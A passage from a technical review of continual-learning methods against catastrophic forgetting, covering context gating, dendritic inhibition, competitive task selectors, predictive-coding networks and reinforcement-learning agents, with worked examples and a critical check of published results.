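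The gates depend on the task signal being the largest source of variation in the input, because Oja's rule finds that source. When the input contained pictures of the actual trees, the task signal was not the largest source, and training became unstable. Restricting the Hebbian step to the weights from the task units solved this, but only because the researchers had already specified which inputs carried the task. *Context Channel Capacity* reported no benefit from using an Oja-type rule to learn features, so the rule may be more useful for linking units to a known context than for finding a good representation.

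Outside the laboratory, the surroundings often signal which task to do. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, a review, gives the example of an adult who works when surrounded by desks in an office and drinks when near a jukebox in a bar. It suggests that Hebbian learning could separate knowledge by grouping inputs that share such features.

Flesch and colleagues tested only two tasks, which a single direction of variation can separate. They expect the approach could extend to more tasks, but cite Masse's finding that gating alone fails as the number of tasks grows. In some other kinds of learning, people do better with mixed practice than with blocked practice, possibly when the tasks have more in common.

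### Inhibition aimed at single dendrites

The gates described so far act on whole units. In the brain, a gate could be much more selective, because different dendrites of one neuron can respond and learn separately. Onasch, Miehl and colleagues modeled this in *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (*Neuron*, published online August 2026).

SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own network, describes a simulation of neuronal assemblies, which are groups of strongly connected neurons that become active together and may store memories. Two assemblies can share neurons, so forming a new one can damage the connections of an old one. In the simulation, each excitatory neuron has several dendritic branches. Inhibitory neurons respond to the context and determine which branches can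 learn, protecting the rest from change.

Miehl (2025) adds that the balance between excitation and inhibition at each dendrite determines whether its connections strengthen or weaken, and by how much. One neuron can therefore join a new assembly through one branch while another branch keeps the connections of an old assembly. XdG would have to switch off the whole neuron to protect those connections, which would also keep it out of the new memory.

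In the simulations, old assemblies survived the formation of new ones, and part of the original input was enough to reactivate them. Assemblies in one brain area could also form linked assemblies in another. The researchers used this linking in a task with pictures that were ambiguous by themselves but came with different sounds. A later area formed separate assemblies for each combination of picture and sound, which distinguished the pictures.

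*How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'*, an October 2026 news report in The Transmitter, calls the model realistic but notes that experiments have yet to confirm that real brains work this way. Experiments in mice show that inhibition affects the balance between stability and flexibility. In *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability*, Marcos (2026) reports that reducing inhibition in part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, helped mice distinguish similar experiences later but made their memories more vulnerable to interference. Increasing inhibition made memories more stable and similar experiences harder to tell apart. But those experiments changed inhibition across a whole type of cell, so they do not test whether the brain can direct it at single dendrites.

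## Competitive learning that chooses the sub-network

The active-dendrite network of Iyer and colleagues did not need a task label because it compared each image with the average image of every task. Two later systems use competition to detect when a new task has begun. Continual competitive memory (CCM) keeps a separate block of prototypes for each task it detects. The Sequential Neural Coding Network pairs a competitive task selector with a network that learns without backpropagation. Both systems number the tasks as they detect them, and a task's number determines which sub-network is active.

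### A memory divided into blocks

Ororbia designed CCM for data that arrives one item at a time, without task labels. CCM first compares each input with only the prototypes in the current block, measuring similarity by direction as many versions of ART do. If the best match exceeds a vigilance threshold, that prototype moves towards the input and its own learning rate falls slightly. Prototypes in the other blocks do not change.

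If nothing in the current block matches, CCM counts a miss and searches the other blocks. A match in an old block adds one to that block's recall count. Once that count passes its limit, CCM makes the block current again. If the miss count passes its own limit first, CCM opens an empty block.

Suppose the vigilance threshold is 0.8, the third miss opens a new block, and the second recall reactivates an old one. Block 1 holds two well-trained prototypes, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A new task then supplies the input (0, 1) repeatedly, and later the first task returns.

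| Input | Best match in current block | Best match in other blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), three times | 0.60 in block 1 | No other blocks | Third miss opens block 2 |
| (0, 1), many more times | Close to 1 in block 2 | Not checked | Block 2 learns the input |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.28 in block 2 | 0.96 in block 1 | One miss and one recall |
| (0.96, 0.28) again | 0.28 in block 2 | 0.96 in block 1 | Second recall makes block 1 current |

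The recall limit has to be lower than the miss limit. Every recall also counts as a miss, so otherwise CCM will open a new block before it can return to the old one. In the published algorithm, good matches do not reset the count of misses, so occasional poor matches add up. If one image in 100 matches badly and the miss limit is 30, a task of 12,000 images produces about 120 misses, enough to open three unnecessary blocks.

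CCM also lets a prototype with few wins learn from an input that fails the threshold, much as Grow When Required does. This fills a new block quickly. But if the task changes before the block's prototypes are well trained, the new task's inputs enter the old task's block without causing a miss.

### Gating a network by block number

CCM can classify inputs by itself, using label counts for each prototype, but Ororbia obtained better results by using it to gate a multilayer network trained with backpropagation. Each block number has a fixed pattern of zeros and ones for every hidden layer, which switches on a small, distinct set of units. The method resembles the random gates of Masse and colleagues, except that CCM supplies the task number.

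At test time, CCM receives a pool of images. It finds the closest prototype to each image across all the blocks, and the block matched by the most images sets the gates for the whole pool. The table gives accuracy after five tasks on Split MNIST and on Split NotMNIST, which uses the letters A to J in many fonts.

| Method | Split MNIST | Split NotMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 61.3% | 62.2% |
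| ART with a limit on the number of units | 72.2% | 78.5% |
| Winner-only learning | 82.9% | 83.9% |
| CCM | 94.2% | 87.8% |
| CCM with gated network | 98.5% | 95.5% |

On Split MNIST, CCM lost an average of 2.1 percentage points on earlier tasks, and the gated network lost less than 0.1. All the competitive methods had at most 125 prototypes, so extra memory does not explain CCM's lead over winner-only learning. That lead shrinks from 11 points on digits to 4 on letters. Ororbia observed that CCM spread its prototypes fairly evenly over the digits, whereas soft competition left much of its capacity unused. The gated network is less closely matched in memory, because it also needs the weights of a second network.

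Ororbia gives each task a label of two numbers, so the five pairs of digits share two outputs. Sharing outputs would explain why the plain network scored as high as 61.3%. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) found that plain networks scored 55% to 63% on Split MNIST when the tasks shared two outputs, and just under 20% when each digit had its own output.

The prototypes, however, seem to have sorted all ten digits. Ororbia also measured how well each method's groups matched the true classes, using the Fowlkes-Mallows index (F) and the adjusted Rand index (A). With n groups of equal size, the two are related approximately by

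$$A = \frac{F - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

CCM scored F = 0.899 and A = 0.888, which fits n = 10. With n = 2, A would be about 0.80. If the accuracy scores used the same ten groups, the prototypes had a harder test than the plain network, and their advantage is larger than the table shows. The gated network had the same easier choice as the plain network, so part of its 4-point gain over CCM may come from the easier test.

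### Predicting the image and the label

*Lifelong Neural Predictive Coding* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Sequential Neural Coding Network. It is based on predictive coding, the theory that each brain area predicts the activity of the area below it and uses the errors to correct itself. The network's hidden layers learn to predict both the image and its label, which are placed at the bottom, whereas an ordinary classifier takes in an image at the bottom and produces a label at the top.

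Each layer ℓ has a list of activities, $z^\ell$. It uses its weights, $W^\ell$, to predict the activities of the layer below, and the difference is the error:

$$\hat{z}^{\,\ell-1} = W^\ell \phi(z^\ell), \qquad e^{\ell-1} = z^{\ell-1} - \hat{z}^{\,\ell-1}$$

where φ is an activation function. The layer then adjusts its own activities to reduce the error below it and to agree better with the prediction from above:

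$$z^\ell \leftarrow b^\ell \odot \left[z^\ell + \beta\left(E^\ell e^{\ell-1} - e^\ell\right)\right]$$

Here $E^\ell$ is a separate set of weights that carries errors upwards, β is a step size, and $b^\ell$ is a gate of zeros and ones. The symbol ⊙ means that each activity is multiplied by its own gate. The network repeats the prediction and correction ten times for each batch, then changes its weights in proportion to

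$$\Delta W^\ell = e^{\ell-1}\,\phi(z^\ell)^{T}$$

This is again an error multiplied by an activity, but each error is available at the connection that uses it, so no signal has to travel back through the whole network.

Suppose one hidden unit predicts a single pixel of value 1. Its prediction weight and error weight are both 0.5, its activity starts at 0, and the step size is 0.5.

1. The first prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so the activity rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 to 0.25.
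2. The second prediction is 0.125 and the error is 0.875, so the activity rises to about 0.47.
3. The prediction is now 0.23 and the error 0.77. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction weight increases by 0.1 × 0.77 × 0.47, or about 0.04.

During training, the network holds both the image and its label fixed at the bottom. At test time, it holds only the image fixed, lets the activities settle, and reads off the predicted label.

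Safa notes that an advantage of this approach over winner-take-all networks is that it makes clear what the learning minimises. In this network, learning minimises half the sum of the squared prediction errors in all the layers.

### A k-winner gate for each task

Every task has a context vector for each hidden layer, with one number per unit. The k units with the largest numbers receive a gate of 1 and the rest receive 0. These gates depend on the task's context rather than the current input, so every input in a task uses the same sub-network. Earlier k-winner layers selected the units that responded most strongly to the current input.

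A unit that is switched off has no activity, so its prediction weights do not change. But when an active unit predicts the activity of a switched-off unit, any nonzero prediction is wrong, and the update pushes that weight towards zero. This can damage what the network learned on an earlier task that used both units. The published rule for the error weights has no gate, so those weights can change even for switched-off units.

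The context vectors also learn. Ororbia and colleagues describe one part of the rule as pushing each task's vector away from the average of the earlier ones, so that different tasks use different units. As printed, this part is

$$-\eta_g\,(g_t - \bar{g})$$

where $g_t$ is the current task's vector and $\bar{g}$ is the average of the earlier ones. Adding this to $g_t$ brings it closer to the average instead. With the reported rate of 0.9, it would cover 90% of the distance in one update, and the tasks would soon have almost the same gates. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since the results would be hard to explain if the tasks shared their gates.

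### Detecting a new task

A new task usually makes the network's label predictions worse. The system therefore keeps a running mean, μ, and variance, σ², of the squared label error. For each new batch, it calculates how far the error is from the mean and updates both:

$$\Delta = \text{error} - \mu, \qquad \mu' = \mu + 0.1\,\Delta, \qquad \sigma'^2 = 0.9\,\sigma^2 + 0.1\,\Delta^2$$

It treats a batch as unusual if the new mean exceeds the old mean by more than two standard deviations, and it declares a new task after five unusual batches in a row. It then waits for 1,000 more examples before checking again, so that the task selector has enough data to learn from.

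This rule would almost never detect anything if followed literally. Suppose the mean error is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new task raises the error to 1.0 and keeps it there.

| | New mean | Old mean plus two standard deviations | Unusual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch of new task | 0.28 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Second batch of new task | 0.35 | 0.79 | No |

The first high error increases the standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.25, so the second batch no longer counts as unusual. For five batches in a row to count as unusual, the error's excess over the mean would have to grow more than sixfold from each batch to the next. A working detector would have to keep the old mean and variance while it counts the five batches, or use another rule that the equations do not show.

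Either way, detection depends on tasks arriving one at a time, with a clear switch between them. If examples of two tasks alternate, the error has no lasting jump. If one task changes slowly into another, the running mean can rise with the error without triggering the test. CCM has a similar difficulty, since mixed tasks would either share a block or make CCM switch repeatedly between blocks.

### A selector trained by guided competition

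The task selector is a small competitive layer with one unit per task. Ororbia and colleagues compare it to the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in choosing between actions. It first compresses each input x with a fixed random matrix R, then adds the result to a running average:

$$\bar{k} \leftarrow 0.35\,\bar{k} + 0.65\,Rx$$

The unit whose weights have the largest dot product with this average wins, and its number selects the context vectors.

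In ordinary competitive learning, the winning unit is also the one that learns, so the selector itself could forget. Ororbia and colleagues avoid this with what they call guided competitive learning. The system counts the task changes it has detected, and during training it updates only the unit whose number matches the count, even if another unit wins. That unit's weights are meant to move towards the running average, but the printed rule again has a minus sign, which would move them away. The system then rescales the weights to a length of 1.

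Guidance protects old units only if the count is right. If the detector misses a change, the selector trains the old task's unit on the new task's data. If it reports a change that didn't happen, one task gets two units. The count rises whenever the detector finds a change, so an old task that returns would get a new number. In their supplement, Ororbia and colleagues mention a further check that lets the selector recognise an old task by a very high dot product. This check serves the same purpose as CCM's recall count.

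### Results on six tasks

The main test used a sequence of six tasks made from three datasets: handwritten digits, clothing images and Google Draw sketches. In the version below, each task had five classes, and the two digit tasks came first. All the networks in the original comparison had three hidden layers of up to 500 units. Learning accuracy is calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer, in points | Learning accuracy |
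|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 24.1% | −75.9 | 87% |
| EWC | 28.0% | −71.4 | 88% |
| HAT | 55.0% | −21.1 | 73% |
| Sequential Neural Coding Network without gate | 42.1% | −40.8 | 76% |
| Sequential Neural Coding Network | 71.6% | −3.1 | 74% |

The gate accounts for almost all the retention. Removing it lowers average accuracy by 29.5 points, although the ungated network learns each task slightly better. The full network also learns each task 13 points less well than a plain network, so its higher average accuracy comes entirely from forgetting less. With the same tasks in a second order, the full network averaged 72.1%, compared with 59.6% for HAT. When the number of classes varied between tasks, it averaged 71.3% and 66.7% in the two orders.

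HAT again forgot more than its masks should allow. Ororbia and colleagues report that it was very sensitive to two of its settings, so this result may not reflect its best performance.

There is a more serious doubt about where the figures came from. In an earlier version of the paper, Ororbia, Mali and colleagues (2019) gave the network a task label for every example and listed its strong dependence on that label as a limitation. According to the 2022 version, the network uses the selector instead. Yet both versions give the same six-task averages and spreads, to three decimal places, for the gated network and the baselines.

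The reported number of correction steps rose from 5 to 10, the rate that should push contexts apart rose from 0.001 to 0.9, and training for the baselines rose from one pass per task to 40. New runs with these changes would not have reproduced every digit, so either one version misstates its settings or the 2022 paper reuses results from a network that received task labels. If the results were reused, the six-task stream tests the gate but not the detector or the selector, and most of the evidence for those two would have to come from the split benchmarks.

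### Whether the tests are class-incremental

The network reached 98.1% on Split MNIST, 98.2% on Split Fashion-MNIST and 95.7% on Split NotMNIST after one pass through each task. Ororbia and colleagues classify their approach as class-incremental because it uses no task labels in training or testing, and Ororbia makes the same claim for CCM.

The absence of task labels does not by itself make a test class-incremental. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) gave each class its own output in the class-incremental tests of *Three scenarios for continual learning*. The Sequential Neural Coding Network reuses its outputs across tasks, so an output alone does not identify the class. In an example from Ororbia and colleagues, the same output stands for the digit 1 in one task and for trousers in the next.

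The system could name the class by combining its output with the selector's task number. An answer would then count as correct only if both parts were right. If the selector were right for 90% of single images and the output for 98% of those, class-incremental accuracy would be about 88%. Average accuracy on reused outputs does not measure class-incremental accuracy, because a network can choose the right output while using the wrong task's context.

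The test is therefore closer to domain-incremental learning. Van de Ven and Tolias also point out that a network with a single set of outputs can still use task identity in its hidden layers. The context gate does this, using an inferred task identity instead of a given one.

The distinction affects comparisons with other methods. Hsu and colleagues tested several methods on Split MNIST with two shared outputs and with ten separate ones. The last column gives the scores that Ororbia and colleagues report for the same kinds of method without task labels. MAS is another form of weight protection.

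| Method | Two shared outputs | Ten outputs | Score in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 58.9% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| SI | 64.8% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| MAS | 68.6% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Replay of stored images | 97.1% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| Training on all tasks together | 98.6% | 97.5% | Not given |
| Sequential Neural Coding Network | Not tested | Not tested | 98.1% |

The scores for the other methods fit the ten-output column, so they appear to come from a harder test than the one used for the Sequential Neural Coding Network. With shared outputs, its lead over replay would be about 1 point instead of 3, and its lead over SI about 33 points instead of 78. A score of 98.1% without stored images would still be very good in the domain-incremental setting if the task had to be inferred from single images.

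### Test images that arrive together

It is not clear that either system has to do that. Both papers calculate accuracy separately for each task, so test images arrive in groups from the same task, and both systems use this grouping.

CCM's majority vote can select the correct block reliably even when each image provides only weak evidence. Suppose each image has a 60% chance of voting for the correct block and otherwise votes for one particular wrong block. With 101 independent images, the correct block wins about 98% of the time, so the gated network works almost as if it had received the task label.

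The selector's running average has a similar effect over a shorter span. The current input contributes 65% of the average and the three before it contribute about 23%, 8% and 3%, so these four inputs together account for 98.5%. Suppose the selector's weights are (1, 0) for task 1 and (0, 1) for task 2, and compression turns an image from task 1 into (0.6, 0.5).

| Average before the image | Average after the image | Task selected |
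|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2), from task 1 images | (0.67, 0.40) | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.9), from task 2 images | (0.43, 0.64) | 2 |

The same image selects a different sub-network depending on what came before it. If images from five equally common tasks were shown in random order, the previous image would belong to another task 80% of the time. Testing the systems on shuffled images, or on single images with the average reset before each one, would show how much they rely on images being grouped by task.

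Some applications do provide grouped inputs. A robot that moves from a kitchen to a garden sees many kitchen images before any garden images, and it makes sense to use them all. But the results should then be compared with those of methods that know the task. On Split MNIST, Hsu and colleagues found that a plain network trained with gradient descent reached 98.0% when it had separate outputs for each pair and a task label to select them. Van de Ven and Tolias found that random gates reached 99.1% in that setting. CCM with a gated network reached a similar 98.5%, and the Sequential Neural Coding Network 98.1%, so this benchmark leaves little room for improvement once the task is known.

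### Scores that do not fit together

Some of the standard deviations in the 2022 paper cannot be correct. It gives the network's Split MNIST accuracy as 0.981 ± 0.300 (mean and standard deviation over ten runs), but ten scores between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.14. The values for several other methods are also too large. These standard deviations make sense as percentage points, which would put the network at 98.1% ± 0.3, and Hsu and colleagues report spreads of a similar size in those units.

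The backward-transfer scores have a different problem. Learning accuracy measures how well a method first learned the tasks. With five tasks, it equals average accuracy minus 0.8 times backward transfer, so it can be calculated from the two published scores. The table shows the results for Split MNIST. iCaRL and Mnemonics are replay methods.

| Method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer, in points | Implied learning accuracy |
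|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, without task labels | 19.0% | −35.7 | 48% |
| iCaRL | 94.0% | −10.0 | 102% |
| Mnemonics | 96.0% | −9.1 | 103% |
| Sequential Neural Coding Network | 98.1% | −0.5 | 98.5% |

A learning accuracy above 100% is impossible. The figure for EWC is possible but implausible, because a network that ends near 20% on this test has normally learned each new pair almost perfectly and then forgotten it. In the supplement, Ororbia and colleagues give the backward transfer of Mnemonics as −99.1 points instead of −9.1, which would imply a learning accuracy of 175%. Ororbia repeats the −99.1 figure in the CCM paper. The main paper and its supplement are also inconsistent about which of the other methods had separate outputs for each task.

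The errors make the new network's margins over other methods unreliable, particularly for forgetting, but they do not show that it performed badly, because its own scores pass this check. The comparison of the network with and without its gate is more trustworthy, because both versions come from the same experiment and their scores are consistent.

### Limits and later work

Ororbia identifies two limitations of CCM. Its thresholds are fixed, although suitable values depend on the data, and it has no cap on the number of prototypes.

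The Sequential Neural Coding Network grows more slowly. Each new task adds one context vector per layer, or 1,500 numbers for three layers of 500 units. However, its separate error weights increase the memory it needs from the start. Ororbia and colleagues also warn that, because of the pause after each detected change, the network may entirely miss a new task with fewer than 1,000 examples.

They expect the method to be harder to use on complex images, because learning to generate an image as well as its label is harder than learning to classify it. The simple images in these tests needed 10 to 20 correction steps, and natural scenes would probably need many more, which would slow both training and use. The network makes only one pass through the data, but each batch takes several rounds of computation.

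Ororbia and colleagues add that the system mainly improves backward transfer and could make the network learn each task less well on more complex data. In the six-task results, the network already learned new tasks less well than a plain one did.

Ororbia proposed replacing the task selector with CCM so that the predictive network could recall old tasks. The 2022 version of the network still uses the simpler selector. *Neuro-mimetic Task-free Unsupervised Online Learning with Continual Self-Organizing Maps*, by some of the same researchers, presents a successor, the continual self-organising map, which has no task blocks or gates. It almost doubled the accuracy of a classical map on three sets of simple images, but because its design is different, this is not a replication of the earlier results.

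Work on combining these parts in a larger system is unfinished. *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition via Hebbian Learning* (2023) describes a cognitive architecture that learned individual reinforcement-learning tasks, but leaves learning different tasks in succession without catastrophic forgetting for future work. It identifies the design of the memory as the main obstacle.

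## Agents that learn online

A reinforcement learning agent, which chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow, can forget even while learning a single task. *Two geometric input transformation methods for fast online reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that when a network learns online, updating its weights as experiences arrive, interference can prevent it from making any progress on one task.

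### Why acting makes forgetting worse

An agent's successive experiences resemble each other. A robot crossing a kitchen sees hundreds of kitchen images in a row, so its data arrives sorted, like a dataset of handwritten digits with all the zeros first. The robot's actions also affect what it sees next, so the data changes whenever its behaviour improves. The agent receives no signal marking these changes. If it discards each experience after one update, it cannot go back to old experiences to relearn what it has forgotten.

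Learning from rewards adds another difficulty, because nobody supplies the correct answers. Many agents estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward they can expect from then on. They improve these estimates by bootstrapping, which uses one estimate as the target for another:

$$\text{target for } V(s) = r + \gamma\,V(s')$$

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. An error in one state's value can therefore spread to every state that leads to it.

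Suppose state X leads to state Y, Y leads to a reward of 1, and Z is a dead end worth 0. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). X activates hidden unit 1, Y activates units 2 and 3, and Z activates units 3 and 4. The weights start at (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and the learning rate is 0.5.

| | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Before the agent visits Z | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
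| After one step of learning at Z | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| After one step of learning at X | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0 |

Learning at Z has damaged the value of X, even though X and Z have no units in common. With ordinary labelled data, the target for X would have stayed at 1. The agent could correct the value of Y by going there again, but its estimates may now keep it away. If another route has an estimated value of 0.8, an agent that always takes the route with the highest estimate will stop visiting Y.

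### What a replay buffer hides

Most deep reinforcement learning avoids these problems with a replay buffer, a store of recent experiences. The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind developed to play Atari games, trains on random batches from its buffer, so it doesn't learn from experiences in the order they occurred. It also computes its training targets with an older copy of itself, called the target network. Both interference and new information in the current network therefore take longer to affect the targets.

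A replay buffer can be far larger than the network. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference in Online Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Self-Organizing Maps*, Lo and Ghiassian (2019) gave their replay agents a buffer of 100,000 experiences for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task in which eight numbers describe each state. Each experience consists of two states, an action and a reward, so the buffer held about 1.8 million numbers, while the network had 9,600 weights. Images take much more space. DQN's original buffer of a million Atari frames needs about 7 GB at 84 × 84 pixels and one byte per pixel.

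A full replay buffer also discards its oldest experiences. Once an agent has stayed on one task long enough to replace everything else in the buffer, it trains on that task alone and can forget the others.

### Sparse features for control

In *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018) tested whether sparse features could let an agent learn without replay. They used four small problems, including Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Puddle World, a navigation task. For each problem, they first trained a network on experiences gathered by following a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions). They then froze the hidden layers and let the agent learn only the output weights online.

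To make the features sparse, they penalised each hidden unit whose average activity $\hat\beta$ rose above a limit β:

$$\text{penalty} = \ln\frac{\hat\beta}{\beta} + \frac{\beta}{\hat\beta} - 1$$

With a limit of 0.1, an average activity of 0.2 costs 0.19, while any average below the limit costs nothing.

The agent learned all four tasks with sparse features. With ordinary features it did poorly on all of them and learned nothing on one, a game of catching falling objects. In Puddle World, Liu and colleagues chose five states far apart and counted the active units that each pair shared. The average was 8.8 with the sparse features and 54.0 with the ordinary ones. The ordinary network's value estimates for these distant states also tended to fall at the same time, which is consistent with interference spreading through bootstrapping.

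Competition did not help here. Keeping only the k most active units left many units dead and removed activity that mattered. The test was also mild, because the hidden layers had already been trained on data from most of each problem and were then frozen, so forgetting could occur only in the output weights.

Learning sparse features online is harder. Pan, Banman and White (2019) report in *Fuzzy Tiling Activations* that Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton tried sparsity penalties that year, and many produced sparse features only by leaving large numbers of units dead. Pan and colleagues therefore built sparsity into the activation function, which divides a unit's range into bins and gives each bin its own output. With four bins between 0 and 1, a value of 0.3 falls in the second and becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). A small change in the value usually leaves this output unchanged, so the gradient is almost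 always zero and gradient descent cannot train the weights that produce the value. The fuzzy version also gives nearby bins nonzero outputs, so 0.3 might become (0.95, 1, 0, 0). Pan and colleagues used 20 bins, of which at most five can be active at once.

The first test of fuzzy tiling used an artificial prediction problem in which networks trained on one example at a time while the inputs drifted. Ordinary networks became less accurate when the correlation in the data, measured from 0 to 1, rose above about 0.5, while networks with fuzzy tiling declined only slightly, even above 0.9.

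In DQN agents, fuzzy tiling improved learning on three of four small control tasks, and the agents did better without a target network than with one. Ordinary networks with the same number of features did not match them. On the fourth task, Lunar Lander, the bins covered too wide a range, from −20 to 20, so many values fell into the same few bins. Narrowing the range to between −1 and 1 improved the results. All the agents still had a replay buffer of 100,000 experiences, so these results show that sparse features can replace the target network, but not that they can replace the buffer.

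### A self-organising map as a gate

Lo and Ghiassian removed both. They gave each hidden unit a prototype in a self-organising map and multiplied the unit's activity by a gate that depends on the distance between the prototype and the current state:

$$g_i = e^{-\lVert x - m_i \rVert / 0.5}$$

The gate is 0.82 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2, so each unit contributes and learns mainly in one region. Unlike a classical map, which grows rigid over time, this one makes larger changes when the match is poor, so it can keep adapting as the agent reaches new places.

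On Mountain Car, the gated agent learned faster and performed better than agents with a target network and a replay buffer of 20,000 experiences. Online agents without the gating map failed or learned very slowly. On Lunar Lander, the gated agent matched the best replay agent's performance and learned faster. Lo and Ghiassian tuned every method and averaged results over 30 runs. The gated network, including its prototypes, had no more weights than the others.

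Their direct measure of interference is less convincing. They multiplied the gradients for pairs of Mountain Car states, so a lower score should mean less interference. The gated agent scored 0.108, the best replay agent 0.169 and the plain online agent 0.174. The last two scores are almost equal, although one of those agents learned the task much better. In a linear network this measure is the overlap multiplied by both errors, so an agent can also score low because it has learned the task and makes small errors.

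A map that never stops adapting can itself forget. If the agent stays in one region for a long time, prototypes from elsewhere may drift towards that region. Lo and Ghiassian tested only single tasks, with states described by two or eight numbers. For images, distance measured on raw pixel values is a much poorer guide to which situations are alike.

### Sub-networks for a sequence of tasks

An agent that learns several distinct tasks and knows which one it is doing can use a separate sub-network for each. In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues (2022) trained one mask per task over a frozen random network, as SupSup does for images. These agents cannot forget, so the open questions were whether an agent could learn control by training only masks and whether old masks could help with new tasks.

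In one version, each new mask starts as a blend in which a random mask gets half the weight and the old masks split the rest equally, so four old masks would get 0.125 each. Training then adjusts both the random mask and the shares. The table shows total scores over repeated tests on all the tasks, and these scores are comparable only within a row. CT-graph and Minigrid are navigation tasks.

| Tasks | Best mask method | EWC | No protection |
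|---|---|---|---|
| Six video games, on levels not used in training | 12,378 | 3,832 | 2,818 |
| CT-graph, eight tasks | 717 | 661 | 147 |
| CT-graph, twelve tasks | 1,558 | 1,565 | 378 |
| Minigrid, ten tasks | 1,405 | 959 | 299 |
| Robot arm, ten tasks | 272 | 9 | 54 |

On the video games, the best mask method also scored 47% more than CLEAR, a replay method. Blending old masks sped up learning on the navigation tasks. On the robot tasks, masks of zeros and ones scored 20, so Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues had to let the masks take continuous values. The robot results come from three runs and vary widely, with a 95% confidence interval of ±125 around the score of 272.

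EWC's near-total failure on the robot arm was probably due to the learning algorithm it was paired with. The ten tasks come from *Continual World*, a benchmark that Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) built from simulated jobs such as hammering a nail and closing a window. They used a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, with which EWC came second among the continual-learning methods.

Their main test presents the ten tasks twice, with a million steps of training each time. Besides forgetting, it measures forward transfer, which is how much earlier tasks speed up a new one. If S is the average success rate during training and $S_0$ is the same figure for an agent that learns only that task, then

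$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{S - S_0}{1 - S_0}$$

An average of 0.7 instead of 0.6 gives a transfer of 0.25. A negative value means that the earlier tasks slowed learning down.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting, in points | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5% | 73 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty on changes to every weight | 43% | 2 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 60% | 2 | −0.17 |
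| PackNet | 80% | 0 | 0.19 |
| Storing every past experience | 12% | 7 | −1.34 |

PackNet, which freezes a separate set of weights for each task, performed best by a wide margin. It even beat training on all the tasks together, which reached 65% at best. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that rewards on different scales compete when an agent learns all the tasks at once.

The agent that stored every experience did badly because it never learned most of the tasks, so it had little to forget. Soft actor-critic trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values. Wołczyk and colleagues generally protected only the actor and let the critic relearn for each task. The replay methods could not treat the two separately, which may explain their failure. If so, value estimates from old tasks interfere with learning new ones.

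PackNet must be given the current task, and also the number of tasks that will follow so that it can divide up its weights. On this benchmark, no method, including a competitive task selector, could infer the task from the agent's observations alone. Each observation lists 12 coordinates for the gripper and nearby objects, but does not indicate what the robot should do with them.

### Losing the ability to learn

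A network can remember old tasks and still become worse at learning new ones, which is called loss of plasticity. In Continual World, an unprotected network's forward transfer fell from 0.32 in the first half of the task sequence to 0.08 in the second, even though the second half repeats the first and should be faster to learn. Nothing in that network was frozen, so protection against forgetting cannot have caused the drop. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the cause is loss of plasticity or interference with how the agent explores.

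Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that networks can gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks. They trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring the network to tell two ImageNet classes apart. Accuracy on a new pair fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% by the 2,000th task, about what a linear network achieves. They always tested the newest task, so forgetting earlier ones could not directly lower the score. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, preserved the ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to new random values.

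Resetting units could make forgetting worse. The algorithm scores each unit by a running average of its recent contribution. If that average keeps 99% of its value at each step, a unit that is inactive for 500 steps retains less than 1% of its score. In a gated network, the units that hold an old task are inactive because the gates are protecting them, but the algorithm can't distinguish them from units that are no longer needed. A system that combines gating with resetting would have to record which units are in use, as Hashemi and colleagues do when they make some units permanent and reset only the others.

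Protection can also reduce plasticity, by amounts that vary widely between methods. In Continual World, penalizing changes to every weight equally almost eliminated forgetting but made new tasks much harder to learn. PackNet also eliminated forgetting, and its forward transfer was about the same as the unprotected network's.

Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations will always need updating.

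That is a good argument for learning continuously, but it does not show how an agent can keep what it still needs. The ImageNet experiments support continual backpropagation as a remedy for loss of plasticity, which is a different problem from forgetting. Sutton and Javed have each addressed forgetting more directly in other work. Sutton co-wrote *Two geometric input transformation methods for fast online reinforcement learning*, which describes ways to transform an agent's inputs so that each update affects fewer situations. Javed and Martha White developed OML, which still forgot a good deal in tests by Beaulieu and colleagues. These results do not solve the problem of forgetting, though they do not rule out a solution.

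### A fast learner and a slow one

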